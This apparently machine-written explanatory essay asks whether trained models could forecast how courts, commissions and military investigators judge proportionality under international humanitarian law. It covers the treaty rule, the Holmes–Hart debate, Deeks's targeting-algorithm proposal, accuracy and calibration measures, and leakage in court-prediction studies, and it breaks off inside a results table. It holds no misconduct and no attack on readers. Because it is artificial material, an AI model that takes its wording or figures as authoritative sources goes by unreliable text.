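# Training machines to predict how courts and review boards will judge proportionality in attack

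## The proportionality rule and who judges an attack afterwards

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It allows some attacks on military targets even when civilians are likely to be killed, but its proportionality rule bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Commanders apply the rule before they strike, and courts, commissions of inquiry and military investigators sometimes judge afterwards whether a commander respected it.

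Researchers in the field of legal judgment prediction train computer models to forecast the outcomes of legal cases. Could such a model forecast how a later reviewer would judge a particular attack, and what would change if commanders or targeting software acted on the forecast? The answers depend largely on what the proportionality rule requires and who the reviewer is.

### The text of the rule

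The standard wording of the proportionality rule comes from a treaty, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 1977). Article 51(5)(b) bans any attack whose expected "incidental" harm to civilians and their property, counting deaths, injuries and damage together, "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must not launch one that would break this rule. Whoever is in charge of an attack already under way must cancel or suspend it once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

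Schmitt and Schauss (2019) point out in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the United States is not a party to the Protocol but generally accepts these provisions as customary law. Customary law binds states that never signed the Protocol, and the ICRC's study of it found that the proportionality rule applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

In a hypothetical case, an armed group directs its rocket teams from a command post in an apartment block, and a commander on the other side can destroy the post with one guided bomb. Fifteen civilians are at home. The commander's staff expect the bomb to kill six of them. They estimate two deaths if it wrecks only the floor it hits and fifteen if the building collapses.

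### What the terms mean

Article 49 defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a patrol returning fire is also attacking. It is harder to say where one attack ends. Several states declared on joining the Protocol that they would consider the advantage from an attack as a whole. The usual example is the Allied bombing of the Pas de Calais in 1944, which was valuable mainly because it misled the Germans about where the landings would come. That advantage is not visible if each raid is judged alone. The lawyer Emanuela-Chiara Gillard, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium*, adds the condition that anyone who counts the advantage of a wider operation must also count the harm it causes. If the command post is one of nine targets in a night's operation and the commander claims the advantage of all nine, the harm to civilians near all nine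 must be counted too.

Harm is incidental when civilians suffer it in the course of an attack directed at a military target. Luigi Daniele has argued that harm stops being incidental once an attack would affect at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military objectives. On that reading, the apartment-block strike might be unlawful without any weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. Sari replies in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* that "incidental" describes an undesired consequence of an attack on a military objective and implies no ratio. Sari's reading fits the text better, since the treaty already uses "excessive" to describe too much harm.

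Deaths, physical injuries and damage to civilian property count as civilian harm, but other effects are disputed. Henderson, in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, leaves out stress, fear and inconvenience, while Gillard sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm. She would also include delayed effects, such as deaths after a power failure, if they were reasonably foreseeable and would not have happened without the attack. Sari treats a high-rise, such as the apartment block, as a single object when its flats depend on one another structurally. The whole building can then become a military objective, and damage to the neighbouring flats may not count, though harm to the residents always does.

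The treaty also does not specify which figure between two and fifteen matters. JS, a commenter on Gillard's post, argued that an outcome is "expected" only if the commander strongly believes it will happen, which would make the figure six. Gillard would count every reasonably foreseeable outcome and give unlikely ones less weight. Adil Haque, also commenting, objected that JS's reading would not bar an attack with a 49 per cent chance of grossly excessive harm if the more likely result was acceptable. Expert groups have split in much the same way. According to Schmitt and Schauss, most of the experts who worked on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which covers cyber operations, thought that harm counts in full once an attacker reasonably expects it, however uncertain it remains. A minority thought that the less likely the harm, the smaller the advantage needed to justify an attack.

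Schmitt and Schauss themselves sketch the harm side as a sum:

Σ (V × P)

Here V is the value given to each civilian or civilian object and P is the probability that the attack harms it. If all fifteen residents count equally and each has a 40 per cent chance of dying, the total is 15 × 0.4 = 6 expected deaths. A strike on a building where six people face certain death gives the same total, though a reviewer might well judge the two strikes differently. The authors warn against using the formula as a mechanical test, and this example supports their warning, because a description of the strike given to a machine would have to include the range of possible deaths as well as the average.

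*The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of about 20 military, academic and government experts, sets out competing readings of the "concrete and direct military advantage" that is weighed against civilian harm. The ICRC's 1987 commentary required the advantage to be substantial and relatively close in time. Political, economic and psychological gains do not count, nor does the hope of pushing the enemy into negotiations. Stopping an armed group's rocket teams from firing does count, but how much depends on circumstances, such as whether the group can set up a new command post by morning. The weight given to the advantage may also depend on the odds of success. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal argued that a target's value should reflect the likelihood of destroying or neutralising it.

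"Excessive" has no definition or numerical threshold. Military manuals illustrate it with easy cases: it is disproportionate to bombard a village because of one sniper, but not to bomb an ammunition dump because a farmer is ploughing beside it. The apartment block falls between these cases, where the commentary leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment". Gillard finds no indication that the imbalance must be large for an attack to break the rule.

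### The war crime sets a higher bar

Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes some disproportionate attacks a war crime. The accused must have launched the attack intentionally and "in the knowledge" that it would cause the harm. The harm must be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage. The article also covers severe, widespread and long-term damage to the natural environment. The elements in Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(iv) Incidental death, injury, or damage* also require prosecutors to prove a link to an international armed conflict and the accused's awareness of the facts that established that an armed conflict existed.

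The experts in Gisel's report agreed that the word "clearly" applies only in criminal law, so an attack can break the proportionality rule without anyone committing the crime. Suppose six deaths would have been excessive, but the commander never looked at the occupancy data and believed that two people would die. The commander's side may have broken the rule, because a reasonable officer would have checked. But a criminal court would struggle to find that the commander had the required knowledge. An acquittal is therefore poor evidence that an attack was lawful, which matters to anyone training a machine on acquittals.

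### Rules and tests that resemble it

Two other targeting rules, distinction and precautions in attack, apply to the same strike. Distinction comes first and allows attackers to aim only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. If the attackers knew the command post had moved out last week, the attack would be unlawful without any need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Precautions are required even when the harm is not excessive. Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and to give effective warning where circumstances permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, planners must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. A strike that kills six people can be proportionate but still illegal if a smaller bomb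 would destroy the post and kill only one.

"Proportionality" has a different meaning in the law of self-defence, where it concerns a state's whole armed response to an attack on it, including how long the response lasts and how far it reaches. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, explains that most scholars measure the response against the purpose of repelling the attack, though some compare it with the scale of the attack itself. Whether a particular strike on an apartment block is excessive under IHL does not depend on whether the state carrying it out is the aggressor or is fighting a lawful war of self-defence.

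In constitutional law, judges use proportionality to review measures that limit rights. They typically ask whether a measure pursues a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, goes no further than necessary and strikes a fair balance. IHL's proportionality rule corresponds only to the last step and forbids only excessive civilian harm. Gillard reasonably cites the balancing of rights against national security as evidence that judges can compare unlike values. But a ruling on surveillance or censorship is not a precedent for how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a command post, and a search of court databases for "proportionality" will return many such rulings.

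### The reasonable commander, and why results do not decide

The phrase "reasonable commander" does not appear in the Protocol. Henderson describes it as the standard for judging a decision, not the person who bears the duty. It came into wider use in 2000, when a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor proposed it. In the *Galić* case, the tribunal's test was whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made sensible use of what could be known at the time, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

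The law therefore requires more than honest belief but less than perfect knowledge. Some experts in Gisel's report thought the standard was unavoidably subjective, while others insisted that the law must aim for an objective one, at least for the state or armed group as a whole. On the second view, an army that lets an untrained lieutenant make a decision beyond his competence is responsible for the result even if he is not criminally liable. Rank also matters in practice, because senior commanders usually have more information and reviewers can expect more of them.

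The treaty refers to harm "expected" and advantage "anticipated", so the assessment is *ex ante*, based on what the decision-maker knew, or should have known, before the attack, although review is *ex post*. The deaths of eleven residents would not alone prove a violation, and an excessive attack would still be unlawful if it killed nobody because the families happened to be out. Under a rule based on results, commanders would be responsible for faulty fuses and sudden arrivals they could not foresee, while reckless commanders would be excused if their bombs failed to explode. Results can still serve as evidence. If several earlier strikes on similar buildings killed twice as many people as estimated, the next estimate ought to change, and a commander who ignored those strikes would look less reasonable.

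### Who reviews, and what they decide

A reviewing body is any court, tribunal, commission, board or military investigator that judges an attack afterwards. Several of them can review the same attack, and they answer different questions.

| Reviewing body | The question it answers | What a finding in the attacker's favour can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal court | Has the prosecution proved that this person committed a crime? | Whether the state broke the proportionality rule |
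| Human rights court | Did the state violate someone's rights, usually the right to life, or fail to investigate a death properly? | Whether any individual committed a crime |
| Civil court | Does the state or another defendant owe compensation? | Whether the attack was lawful, if the claim failed on immunity or a time limit |
| Commission of inquiry | What happened, and does the evidence point to violations of international law? | Whether the same evidence would persuade a criminal court |
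| Military investigation | What happened, did personnel follow the law and their orders, and should anyone face discipline or procedures change? | Whether an outside body with the same file would agree |

Prosecutors often assess proportionality themselves and close the case before any judge sees it. ICC prosecutors and Germany's federal prosecutor have both done this.

Military investigators also apply rules stricter than IHL. NATO said it planned its 2011 Libya strikes with a "zero expectation" of civilian death or injury, a policy it described as going beyond the law. An investigator applying such a policy could fault the apartment-block strike even if the expected deaths were two rather than six, without finding any breach of IHL.

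### The task for a machine

The prediction task is this: from the facts known before the strike, estimate the probability that a named reviewing body would find it lawful. In symbols, the machine estimates

P(body B finds the attack lawful | x)

where x stands for those facts and the vertical bar means "given". The result is the strike's *predicted approval*. The body needs a name because one strike can have a high predicted approval before a criminal court and a low one before a commission of inquiry. The number of residents who actually died stays out of x, since nobody had it when the commander decided.

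A *model* is a mathematical procedure that turns a description of a case into a number. Each item in the description is a *feature*, such as the six expected deaths, the range of two to fifteen, the type of bomb, the hour, or the importance of the command post. A *label* is the answer attached to a past case, here the finding of a reviewing body. In *training*, a computer runs the model on many labelled cases and adjusts its internal settings until its outputs come close to the labels. The model can then score a case that has no label. If the model is sound, a score of 0.7 for the apartment block means that the reviewing body would approve about seven in ten strikes with that score.

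Training a model on reviewers' findings is appealing partly because nobody has to define "excessive" in code. Roscini, discussing self-defence, doubts that notions as abstract and dependent on context as necessity and proportionality can be put into computer code. A model trained on findings instead learns whatever pattern the reviewers' decisions contain. If those decisions contain no stable pattern, or if there are very few of them, training cannot supply one.

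Roscini also distinguishes predictive software, which forecasts the probability of an event, from prescriptive software, which recommends a course of action. A program that returns 0.7 for the apartment block is predictive. It becomes prescriptive if it also recommends a bomb or a time of night that would raise the figure to 0.9.

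## Law as a prediction of what courts will decide

Lawyers made their living by predicting court decisions long before anyone could train a model to do it. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that people pay lawyers to tell them when courts are likely to take their money or send them to jail. He concluded that "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" were all he meant by the law. On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing or failing to do certain things.

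Holmes asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, in order to keep it apart from morality. The bad man has no interest in right and wrong but wants to stay out of jail. He does not care whether the state calls a payment a fine or a tax if the sum is the same. Holmes denied that this was cynical. He called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life" and wanted his listeners to set morality aside only while they learned what the law was.

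In Holmes's account, lawyers forecast rulings by picking out the facts that matter, much as a programmer chooses features for a model. A lawyer describing a contract dispute leaves out the client's white hat because the court would rule the same way without it. Lawyers had six centuries of law reports to work from, and Holmes thought that one generation's reports restated nearly the whole law of a jurisdiction. There are far fewer decisions on proportionality in attack.

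### From forecasts to instructions

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule. Drivers can easily follow it, but it is too strict on some nights and too lax on others. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard. It fits every situation, but drivers may learn what it required only when a court rules against them. Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), expected technology to make the choice between the two unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, which Casey and Niblett call *microdirectives*, one for each possible situation. A person facing a legal choice would receive the command that applied.

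The legal scholars Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, quote an earlier description by the same pair, in which the citizen "does not have to weigh the reasonableness of her actions". They also discuss the tax law question of whether a ride-hailing driver is an employee or an independent contractor, which depends on many facts about the relationship. Benjamin Alarie has argued that a model can give a reliable answer within minutes. The method suits a question that courts answer repeatedly.

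The proportionality rule is a standard too. A microdirective for the apartment-block strike might read "one guided bomb, after 23:00" or "do not strike tonight". It would spare the commander from weighing six expected deaths against the advantage of stopping the rocket teams, but the rule requires whoever decides on the attack to do that weighing.

### Deeks's proposal for armed conflict

In *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes a more cautious proposal for algorithms that take account of IHL without deciding what is lawful. Like Roscini, she recognizes that abstract legal concepts are hard to put into code. Tax software does this, but her proposal is closer to the bail hearing, where a judge receives a prediction of how dangerous the defendant is and then makes the decision.

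Her summary for the Lieber Institute (2022) sets out three phases:

1. Lawyers and programmers identify the IHL rules that matter for a type of operation and the facts that bear on them. To predict whether a detainee poses an imperative threat to security, they might choose features such as past hostile acts, age, earlier detentions, links to armed groups, tribal relationships and communications networks.
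2. Programmers, working with lawyers and military operators, code those features and train the algorithm on past cases. They can build it for a narrow purpose and have it display only recommendations with a high level of confidence.
3. The algorithm produces a prediction about a person or object, with a confidence level. Military lawyers decide whether the person or object meets the legal test and advise the commander.

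For the apartment block, such software might estimate whether the command post is still there or how many residents will be at home at two in the morning, but it would not estimate whether six deaths are excessive. Deeks mentions that militaries may want algorithms to predict whether an attack would be proportional, but her procedure leaves that conclusion to lawyers.

Predicting the facts of an attack and predicting whether reviewers will approve it require different training data. Programmers can check an occupancy estimate against a count of residents, and a damage estimate against the actual damage. To train a model to predict approval, they need the findings of reviewing bodies, which are scarcer and are themselves judgments.

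Deeks expects her algorithms to make targeting and detention decisions faster and more accurate. She also expects benefits from building them. Officials would have to agree in advance on which bodies of law apply and which facts matter, and people outside the Defense Department would have more opportunity to take part. Militaries could reconstruct and audit their decisions more easily. Putting numbers on features and confidence levels might also push officers to explain what drives the decisions they make without computers. Some of these benefits do not depend on accurate predictions, since an army could also get a list of agreed factors and an audit trail from a well-designed form.

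Deeks acknowledges that the algorithms would need a lot of good data, frequent retesting and protection against hacking, and that lawyers and programmers would have to learn a good deal about each other's work. She would keep lawyers in the process at least until "hyperwar", meaning combat too fast for humans to make decisions.

### The argument for following a forecast

Holmes's theory of law and Casey and Niblett's microdirective combine into an argument for something bolder than Deeks's plan:

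1. An attack is "excessive" if competent reviewing bodies would find it so.
2. The past findings of those bodies follow a pattern.
3. A machine can learn the pattern and apply it to a planned attack.
4. A commander who follows the machine's forecast therefore complies with the proportionality rule.

The three premises do not establish the conclusion, because someone could accept all three and still deny that acting on a correct forecast is the same as obeying the rule.

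### Is "excessive" whatever reviewers would say?

Holmes's theory is useful to a client asking for advice but much less useful to a judge. First Things' *What Is Law?* compares Holmes's bad man with a "good judge" and argues that a judge who wants to decide a disputed question according to law gets no help from a prediction of his own ruling.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed the objection in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that a prediction theory can at best cover what private people and their advisers say about the law, because a court that states a rule is giving the standard it means to decide by. Hart compared courts to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but it can still be wrong, for example if the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved. Players who call out the score apply the same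 scoring rule, but without the scorer's authority. Their calls would be predictions only in a different game, "scorer's discretion", where the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses.

The first premise treats "excessive" as meaning whatever a tribunal would find excessive. On that definition, it would make no sense to say that a tribunal had misapplied the rule. But if a tribunal approved the bombardment of a village because of one sniper, lawyers could still say that it had misapplied the rule, even if the ruling were final.

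Yet Hart accepted that predicting courts' decisions is often useful. Every rule has clear cases and doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates. In doubtful cases, he wrote, often the only useful answer to a question about the law is "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do". He also described standards of reasonable care, under which people must strike a balance for themselves and may learn only afterwards that a court would have struck it differently. "Excessive" works in the same way, and the apartment block is a doubtful case. A forecast could be good evidence of what the law requires there, perhaps the best available. But a forecast could also correctly predict a mistaken ruling and so mislead about the law, a possibility the first premise excludes.

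The commander resembles Holmes's client in facing someone else's ruling, so a forecast of that ruling is informative, but also resembles Hart's judge in having to apply the rule, whether or not a court ever looks at the case. Reviewers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded. If commanders ask only what reviewers would conclude, nobody compares the civilian deaths with the military advantage. The closest comparison is perhaps a trial judge whose rulings can be appealed. She studies the appeal court's decisions because they help her understand the law, but she would be neglecting her job if she ruled solely on the odds of being overturned.

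A commander who thought like the bad man would also count the chance of escaping review. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that any body will examine the strike and a 60 per cent chance that, if one does, it will find the strike unlawful. The risk of an adverse finding is

0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012

or 1.2 per cent. On Holmes's theory, the commander's duty has almost disappeared. Predicted approval avoids this result because it assumes that the review takes place, which gives the strike a score of 0.4. But that assumption abandons the bad man's point of view. It treats a reviewer's finding as an informed opinion about the law, worth having even when nobody will be punished.

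### Is there a pattern that a machine can learn?

Holmes himself gave a reason to be cautious about the second premise. He thought that judges, behind the logic of their judgments, choose between competing interests that nobody can measure exactly, and that their decision may only reflect "the preference of a given body in a given time and place". Such preferences can form a pattern, but it belongs to one body in one period, and new judges or a change in public opinion could break it.

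Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, compare legal prediction to forecasting a storm's path from records of 10,000 earlier clouds, except that human behaviour, unlike the physics of clouds, can change quickly. They also worry about accidental patterns. Given enough variables, some will correlate by chance, as Maine's divorce rate did with American margarine consumption from 2000 to 2009. In a 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues, the group of words that best predicted rulings on private and family life included "son", "result" and "russian". Pasquale and Cashwell warn that a court using such a model to rank new applications might put cases about sons ahead of cases about daughters.

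The best reply is to let lawyers choose the features, as Deeks proposes. A model that receives only expected deaths, the importance of the target and the available alternatives cannot learn anything from white hats. But it can still learn bias from the labels. If military investigators have been lenient towards their own side, a model trained on their findings will reproduce that leniency even though it uses only relevant facts.

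The small number of past findings is a separate problem. Endicott and Yeung note that only a tiny proportion of legal complaints reach judgment, and that these may have little in common with the next case. Thomas Burri argues that international law as a whole offers too little data for a machine to learn sound legal assessment. Deeks (2020), in *High-Tech International Law*, disagrees and points to research on international economic law. She thinks government lawyers could use predictive tools to advise on how an arbitration panel will rule. Her reply is convincing for investment law, which has thousands of treaties to analyse, but much less so for the law of targeting.

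Some people support machine judging because human judges are inconsistent. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, reports the argument of Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony that judgments contain "noise", or unwanted variation. One judge is harsher than another, and the same judge may be harsher after his football team loses. An algorithm could at least treat identical cases identically. This is an argument for using machines as judges, but it is in tension with the second premise, because the more reviewers' findings depend on who sat and what mood they were in, the less a model can learn from them.

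On the third premise, Pasquale and Cashwell doubt that existing systems are as accurate as claimed, but accept that prediction may improve. Their main objections, like those of other critics, would apply even to a machine that predicted very accurately.

### Would following the forecast be compliance?

Tasioulas distinguishes conforming to a rule from complying with it. An action conforms if it matches what the rule requires, whatever the person's reason for acting. People comply when the rule guides what they do. A commander who called off an excessive attack because of a coin toss would have conformed without complying.

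Defenders of machine judging think that conforming is enough. Tasioulas cites Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Richard Susskind urges people to judge a machine by its results, not by whether it works as humans do. Their view has force in war because the residents of the apartment block need the commander to call off an excessive attack, and his reasons matter much less to them.

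But commanders need the reasoning to get the results. Suppose the software shows only a score of 0.9, and twenty guests then arrive at the block for a wedding party. A commander who has considered who is in the building and why the command post is worth destroying can see that the assessment has changed and the attack may have to stop. A commander who has only the score may not know that it was based on fifteen people being at home.

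Reviewers would still condemn about one in ten strikes that score 0.9, so someone has to set a cut-off to turn the forecast into a microdirective. The Protocol does not specify whether that cut-off should be 0.5 or 0.99, and whoever sets it decides how much risk of an unlawful attack the army will accept.

Pasquale and Cashwell object more broadly to what they call a "jurisprudence of behaviorism", which ignores a judge's reasons and treats the judge as a box that turns inputs into decisions. A Wisconsin government lawyer defending sentencing software answered this kind of criticism by saying that a judge's head is "a black box, too". Pasquale and Cashwell reply that judges must explain important decisions, and that people can question them and rebuke them for discrimination. This reply is less persuasive for commanders, because the Protocol does not require anyone to publish the reasons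 for a strike. A stored record of the model's inputs might help investigators more than an officer's memory would, but it would not explain why the commander thought six deaths were acceptable.

Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, imagines software that can predict with certainty how the law applies to anyone in any situation. Nobody can work out its answers except by running it. He distinguishes two reasons for wanting predictable law. The first, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, is that it lets people plan, and he agrees that the software would help with this. The second, which comes from John Locke, is that it protects people from arbitrary power, which requires that they can understand and contest official decisions.

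In war, the forecast would help the commander plan, but the residents exposed to power could not see or dispute it. An army could answer Weber by publishing its model and the cases behind it, which would give outside lawyers something more definite to challenge than the word "excessive". However, publication would also show the enemy how the army values its targets and how many nearby civilians would deter an attack, so few armies are likely to agree to it.

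Weber also fears that law will stop applying to everyone alike once software treats people as collections of data points. A similar problem arises between armies, because the same strike might score 0.9 when software predicts the judgment of one army's investigators and 0.4 when it predicts the judgment of another's. IHL binds both sides equally, but if "excessive" meant whatever each army's own reviewers would find excessive, each army would have its own rule. Using a single international court as the reviewer for both would remove the difference, but it would leave very few decisions to learn from.

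Endicott and Yeung object to letting software decide cases, even if it predicts a tribunal's rulings without error. They imagine an overloaded tribunal that can hand its simpler cases either to newly qualified solicitors or to such software. They would choose the solicitors, even though the solicitors would sometimes decide differently from the tribunal. The solicitors hear arguments and decide for reasons, so they can answer for their decisions. The software only simulates a judgment, for which nobody is responsible. Endicott and Yeung are happy for computers to run traffic lights, because nobody needs to justify which lane gets the green light. A decision to kill civilians in the course of an attack requires a justification.

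The strongest reply concerns the harm that relying on humans can cause. Endicott and Yeung admit that human tribunals are sometimes arbitrary but consider this an acceptable drawback. In targeting, civilians would suffer the consequences. If forecasts prevented excessive attacks that commanders would otherwise launch, an army would find it hard to justify not using them.

Endicott and Yeung do not object to software that drafts a will for someone to sign, revise or ignore. A commander could likewise use a forecast without giving up human judgment. A low score for the apartment block would be a good reason to recheck the occupancy data or look for a smaller bomb. A high score would be a weaker reason to go ahead, since it may only mean that the reviewers are lenient or that the standard of proof is hard to meet.

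## Forecasting a decision versus recognising one already written

A forecast of a reviewer's finding is useful to a commander only if it is reliable, and most published research on ordinary courts does not test whether machines can forecast decisions. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers that claim to predict court decisions and found that only 12, about 7 per cent, used data suitable for predicting a decision that nobody had made yet. Most of the others gave the model text from the judgment it was meant to predict. High reported accuracy, such as 99 per cent for French courts in one paper and 98 per cent for the European Court of Human Rights in another, therefore does not by itself show that a model can forecast.

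### Three tasks that share a name

Computer scientists often use "prediction" for any answer a model gives about an example that was not in its training data, while lawyers mean a statement about the future. To end the confusion, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, gave three tasks separate names.

*Outcome identification* means finding a ruling that the text already states, as when a program reads a whole judgment and reports "violation". This is useful for extracting the labels needed before training can start. In *outcome-based judgment categorisation*, the researcher removes the ruling, gives the model another part of the judgment, usually the court's account of the facts, and asks which ruling goes with that part. *Outcome forecasting* uses only material that existed before the decision, such as a complaint, the parties'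 briefs or the ruling of a lower court.

Medvedeva and McBride give several reasons why the court's account of the facts is not a fair substitute for what the parties knew beforehand. The two sides usually dispute what happened, and each revises its story in answer to the other. Witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing. The court then decides which version to believe, and its judgment records mainly the facts that matter under the legal rules it has chosen to apply. A lawyer advising a client a year earlier does not yet have the other side's replies, the hearing testimony, or the court's choice of facts and rules.

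Suppose a commission of inquiry condemns the strike on the apartment block, and the factual part of its report mentions that the attackers' occupancy data were three weeks old. Before the inquiry, the two sides may have disagreed about the age of the data, and nobody knew whether the commission would think it important. A model given that sentence gets part of the commission's reasoning along with the facts.

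*Leakage* occurs when a model's input includes information that reveals the outcome and would not have been available when a real forecast was needed. Records of attacks can cause leakage in a way that most lawsuit records do not, because a commander needs the forecast before the attack, while a litigant's lawyer can use everything in the file up to the day of judgment. Even a prosecutor's opening brief comes too late for the commander, because the prosecutor wrote it after the strike and probably gave the number of dead.

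### Accuracy, base rate and calibration

Suppose a military investigator has reviewed 1,000 strikes and found 950 lawful and 50 unlawful. The *base rate* of lawful findings, or how often they occur, is 95 per cent. A program that labels every strike lawful therefore has an *accuracy* (the share of cases it gets right) of 95 per cent, without using any information about the strikes or detecting any of the unlawful ones.

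If 50 of 1,000 strikes are unlawful, a model that marks every strike as lawful is 95 per cent accurate. A model that marks 80 strikes as unlawful and is right about 40 of them has the same accuracy, because it wrongly marks 40 lawful strikes and misses 10 unlawful ones. But the second model finds four-fifths of the unlawful strikes, which are the ones the army would most want to know about.

Two other measures bring out the difference. *Precision* is the share of the model's "unlawful" answers that are correct, here 40 out of 80, or 0.5. *Recall* is the share of unlawful strikes that the model finds, here 40 out of 50, or 0.8. The *F1 score* combines them:

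F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3 ≈ 0.62

Researchers often calculate an F1 score for each outcome and take the plain average, called *macro-F1*, so that a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. The model has a macro-F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.49 for a program that always answers "lawful".

A model is *well calibrated* if about 70 per cent of the strikes it scores at 0.7 turn out to be lawful, and about 90 per cent of those it scores at 0.9. Commanders would need good calibration to set a cut-off, because a strike scored at 0.9 whose true probability of being lawful is 0.6 is four times as likely to be unlawful as its score implies. A useful model must also give high scores to some strikes and low scores to others. In the example, a program that gives every strike a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the apartment block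 from an isolated ammunition dump.

The *Brier score* rewards both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the probability a model gave and what happened:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Here n is the number of cases, p is the probability and y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A convenient benchmark is the score of someone who always states the base rate b, which is b × (1 − b). With a base rate of 95 per cent, that is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

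### Strasbourg, from 79 per cent downwards

The 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues, whose lists of predictive words Pasquale and Cashwell criticised, reported 79 per cent accuracy on 584 cases of the European Court of Human Rights. The court decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Of these cases, 250 concerned torture and inhuman treatment, 254 concerned private and family life, and only 80 concerned the right to a fair trial. O'Sullivan and Beel (2019), in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, found the small number of fair-trial cases peculiar because most of the court's judgments involve that right.

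Another flaw, according to *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, was that the text given to the model still contained some of the court's arguments, with references to the outcome. In *Using machine learning*, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) corrected such extraction errors, extended the work to nine articles of the Convention and reached an average accuracy of 75 per cent. This was still categorisation, since the facts came from finished judgments.

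O'Sullivan and Beel then compared such models with a simple guess. They trained models for twelve articles on equal numbers of violations and non-violations and tested them on judgments in their natural proportions. The models were right 68.83 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common past outcome for each article was right 86.68 per cent of the time.

Part of the gap arises because the training and test sets had different proportions of violations. For the right to a fair trial, the training set contained 504 judgments of each kind, but the test set had 539 violations and 56 non-violations. If a model trained on the balanced set gives a case a 40 per cent chance of being a violation, the odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67 to 1. In the natural mix, violations outnumber non-violations by about 9.6 to 1, so the odds should be 0.67 × 9.6, or about 6.4 to 1, which is a probability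 of about 87 per cent. Without this correction the model predicts "no violation", and most of the errors O'Sullivan and Beel found were wrong predictions of no violation. A model trained on equal numbers of approved and condemned strikes would need the same correction. That requires the true base rate, which is hard to establish when armies investigate only some of their attacks.

None of these experiments used documents from before the judgment. For some applications, the Strasbourg court sends the government a summary of the applicant's story with questions to answer, and publishes the document, often years before it decides. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues matched these *communicated cases* to their outcomes and trained the same kinds of model twice on the same set of cases, once with the facts from the final judgment and once with the early summary. Medvedeva and McBride report that the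 best model had an F1 score of 0.92 on the final judgments and 0.64 on the early documents. Accuracy on the early documents was between 65 and 68 per cent, depending on the year of the test cases.

Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the final judgment also reflects the government's reply, which a well-informed forecaster could have read before the ruling. The early documents also contain hints about the outcome, since the court communicates only about 15 to 20 per cent of applications and its questions often show how it views the complaint legally.

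Studies of other courts that used early documents had similar results. Medvedeva and McBride list accuracies of 61 per cent from complaints in US civil cases and 67 per cent from plaintiffs' claims. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues describe an American experiment in which models predicted whether the bar association would investigate complaints about lawyers' misconduct. The best F1 score was 0.52 from the text of the complaint alone. It rose to 0.70 when the researchers added codes that the association's intake staff had assigned after reading the complaint, so the largest gain came from a human's first assessment of the case.

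### How much of a good score is leakage?

The UK Employment Tribunal hears workplace disputes, such as those over unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. It publishes its judgments, but researchers can rarely get the claim forms and employers' replies, so they have to work from finished judgments. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much using finished judgments inflates the prediction results.

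Watson and colleagues collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, the models received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the case's facts, typically about 80 words. A language model wrote the summaries and was instructed to leave out the result. The models had to classify each claim's outcome as a win for the claimant, a loss or something else, such as an order to submit more evidence. They were tested on 1,128 claims that an expert had labelled by hand from the full judgments.

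The model the researchers examined most closely used 5,000 three-word phrases as its features. A language model picked out 200 of these that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". The researchers then removed the 200 phrases in different ways, and also tried a model that used only those phrases.

| What the model, or person, had to work with | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
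| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| All phrases in training, but not the 200 giveaways in the test | 60.85 |
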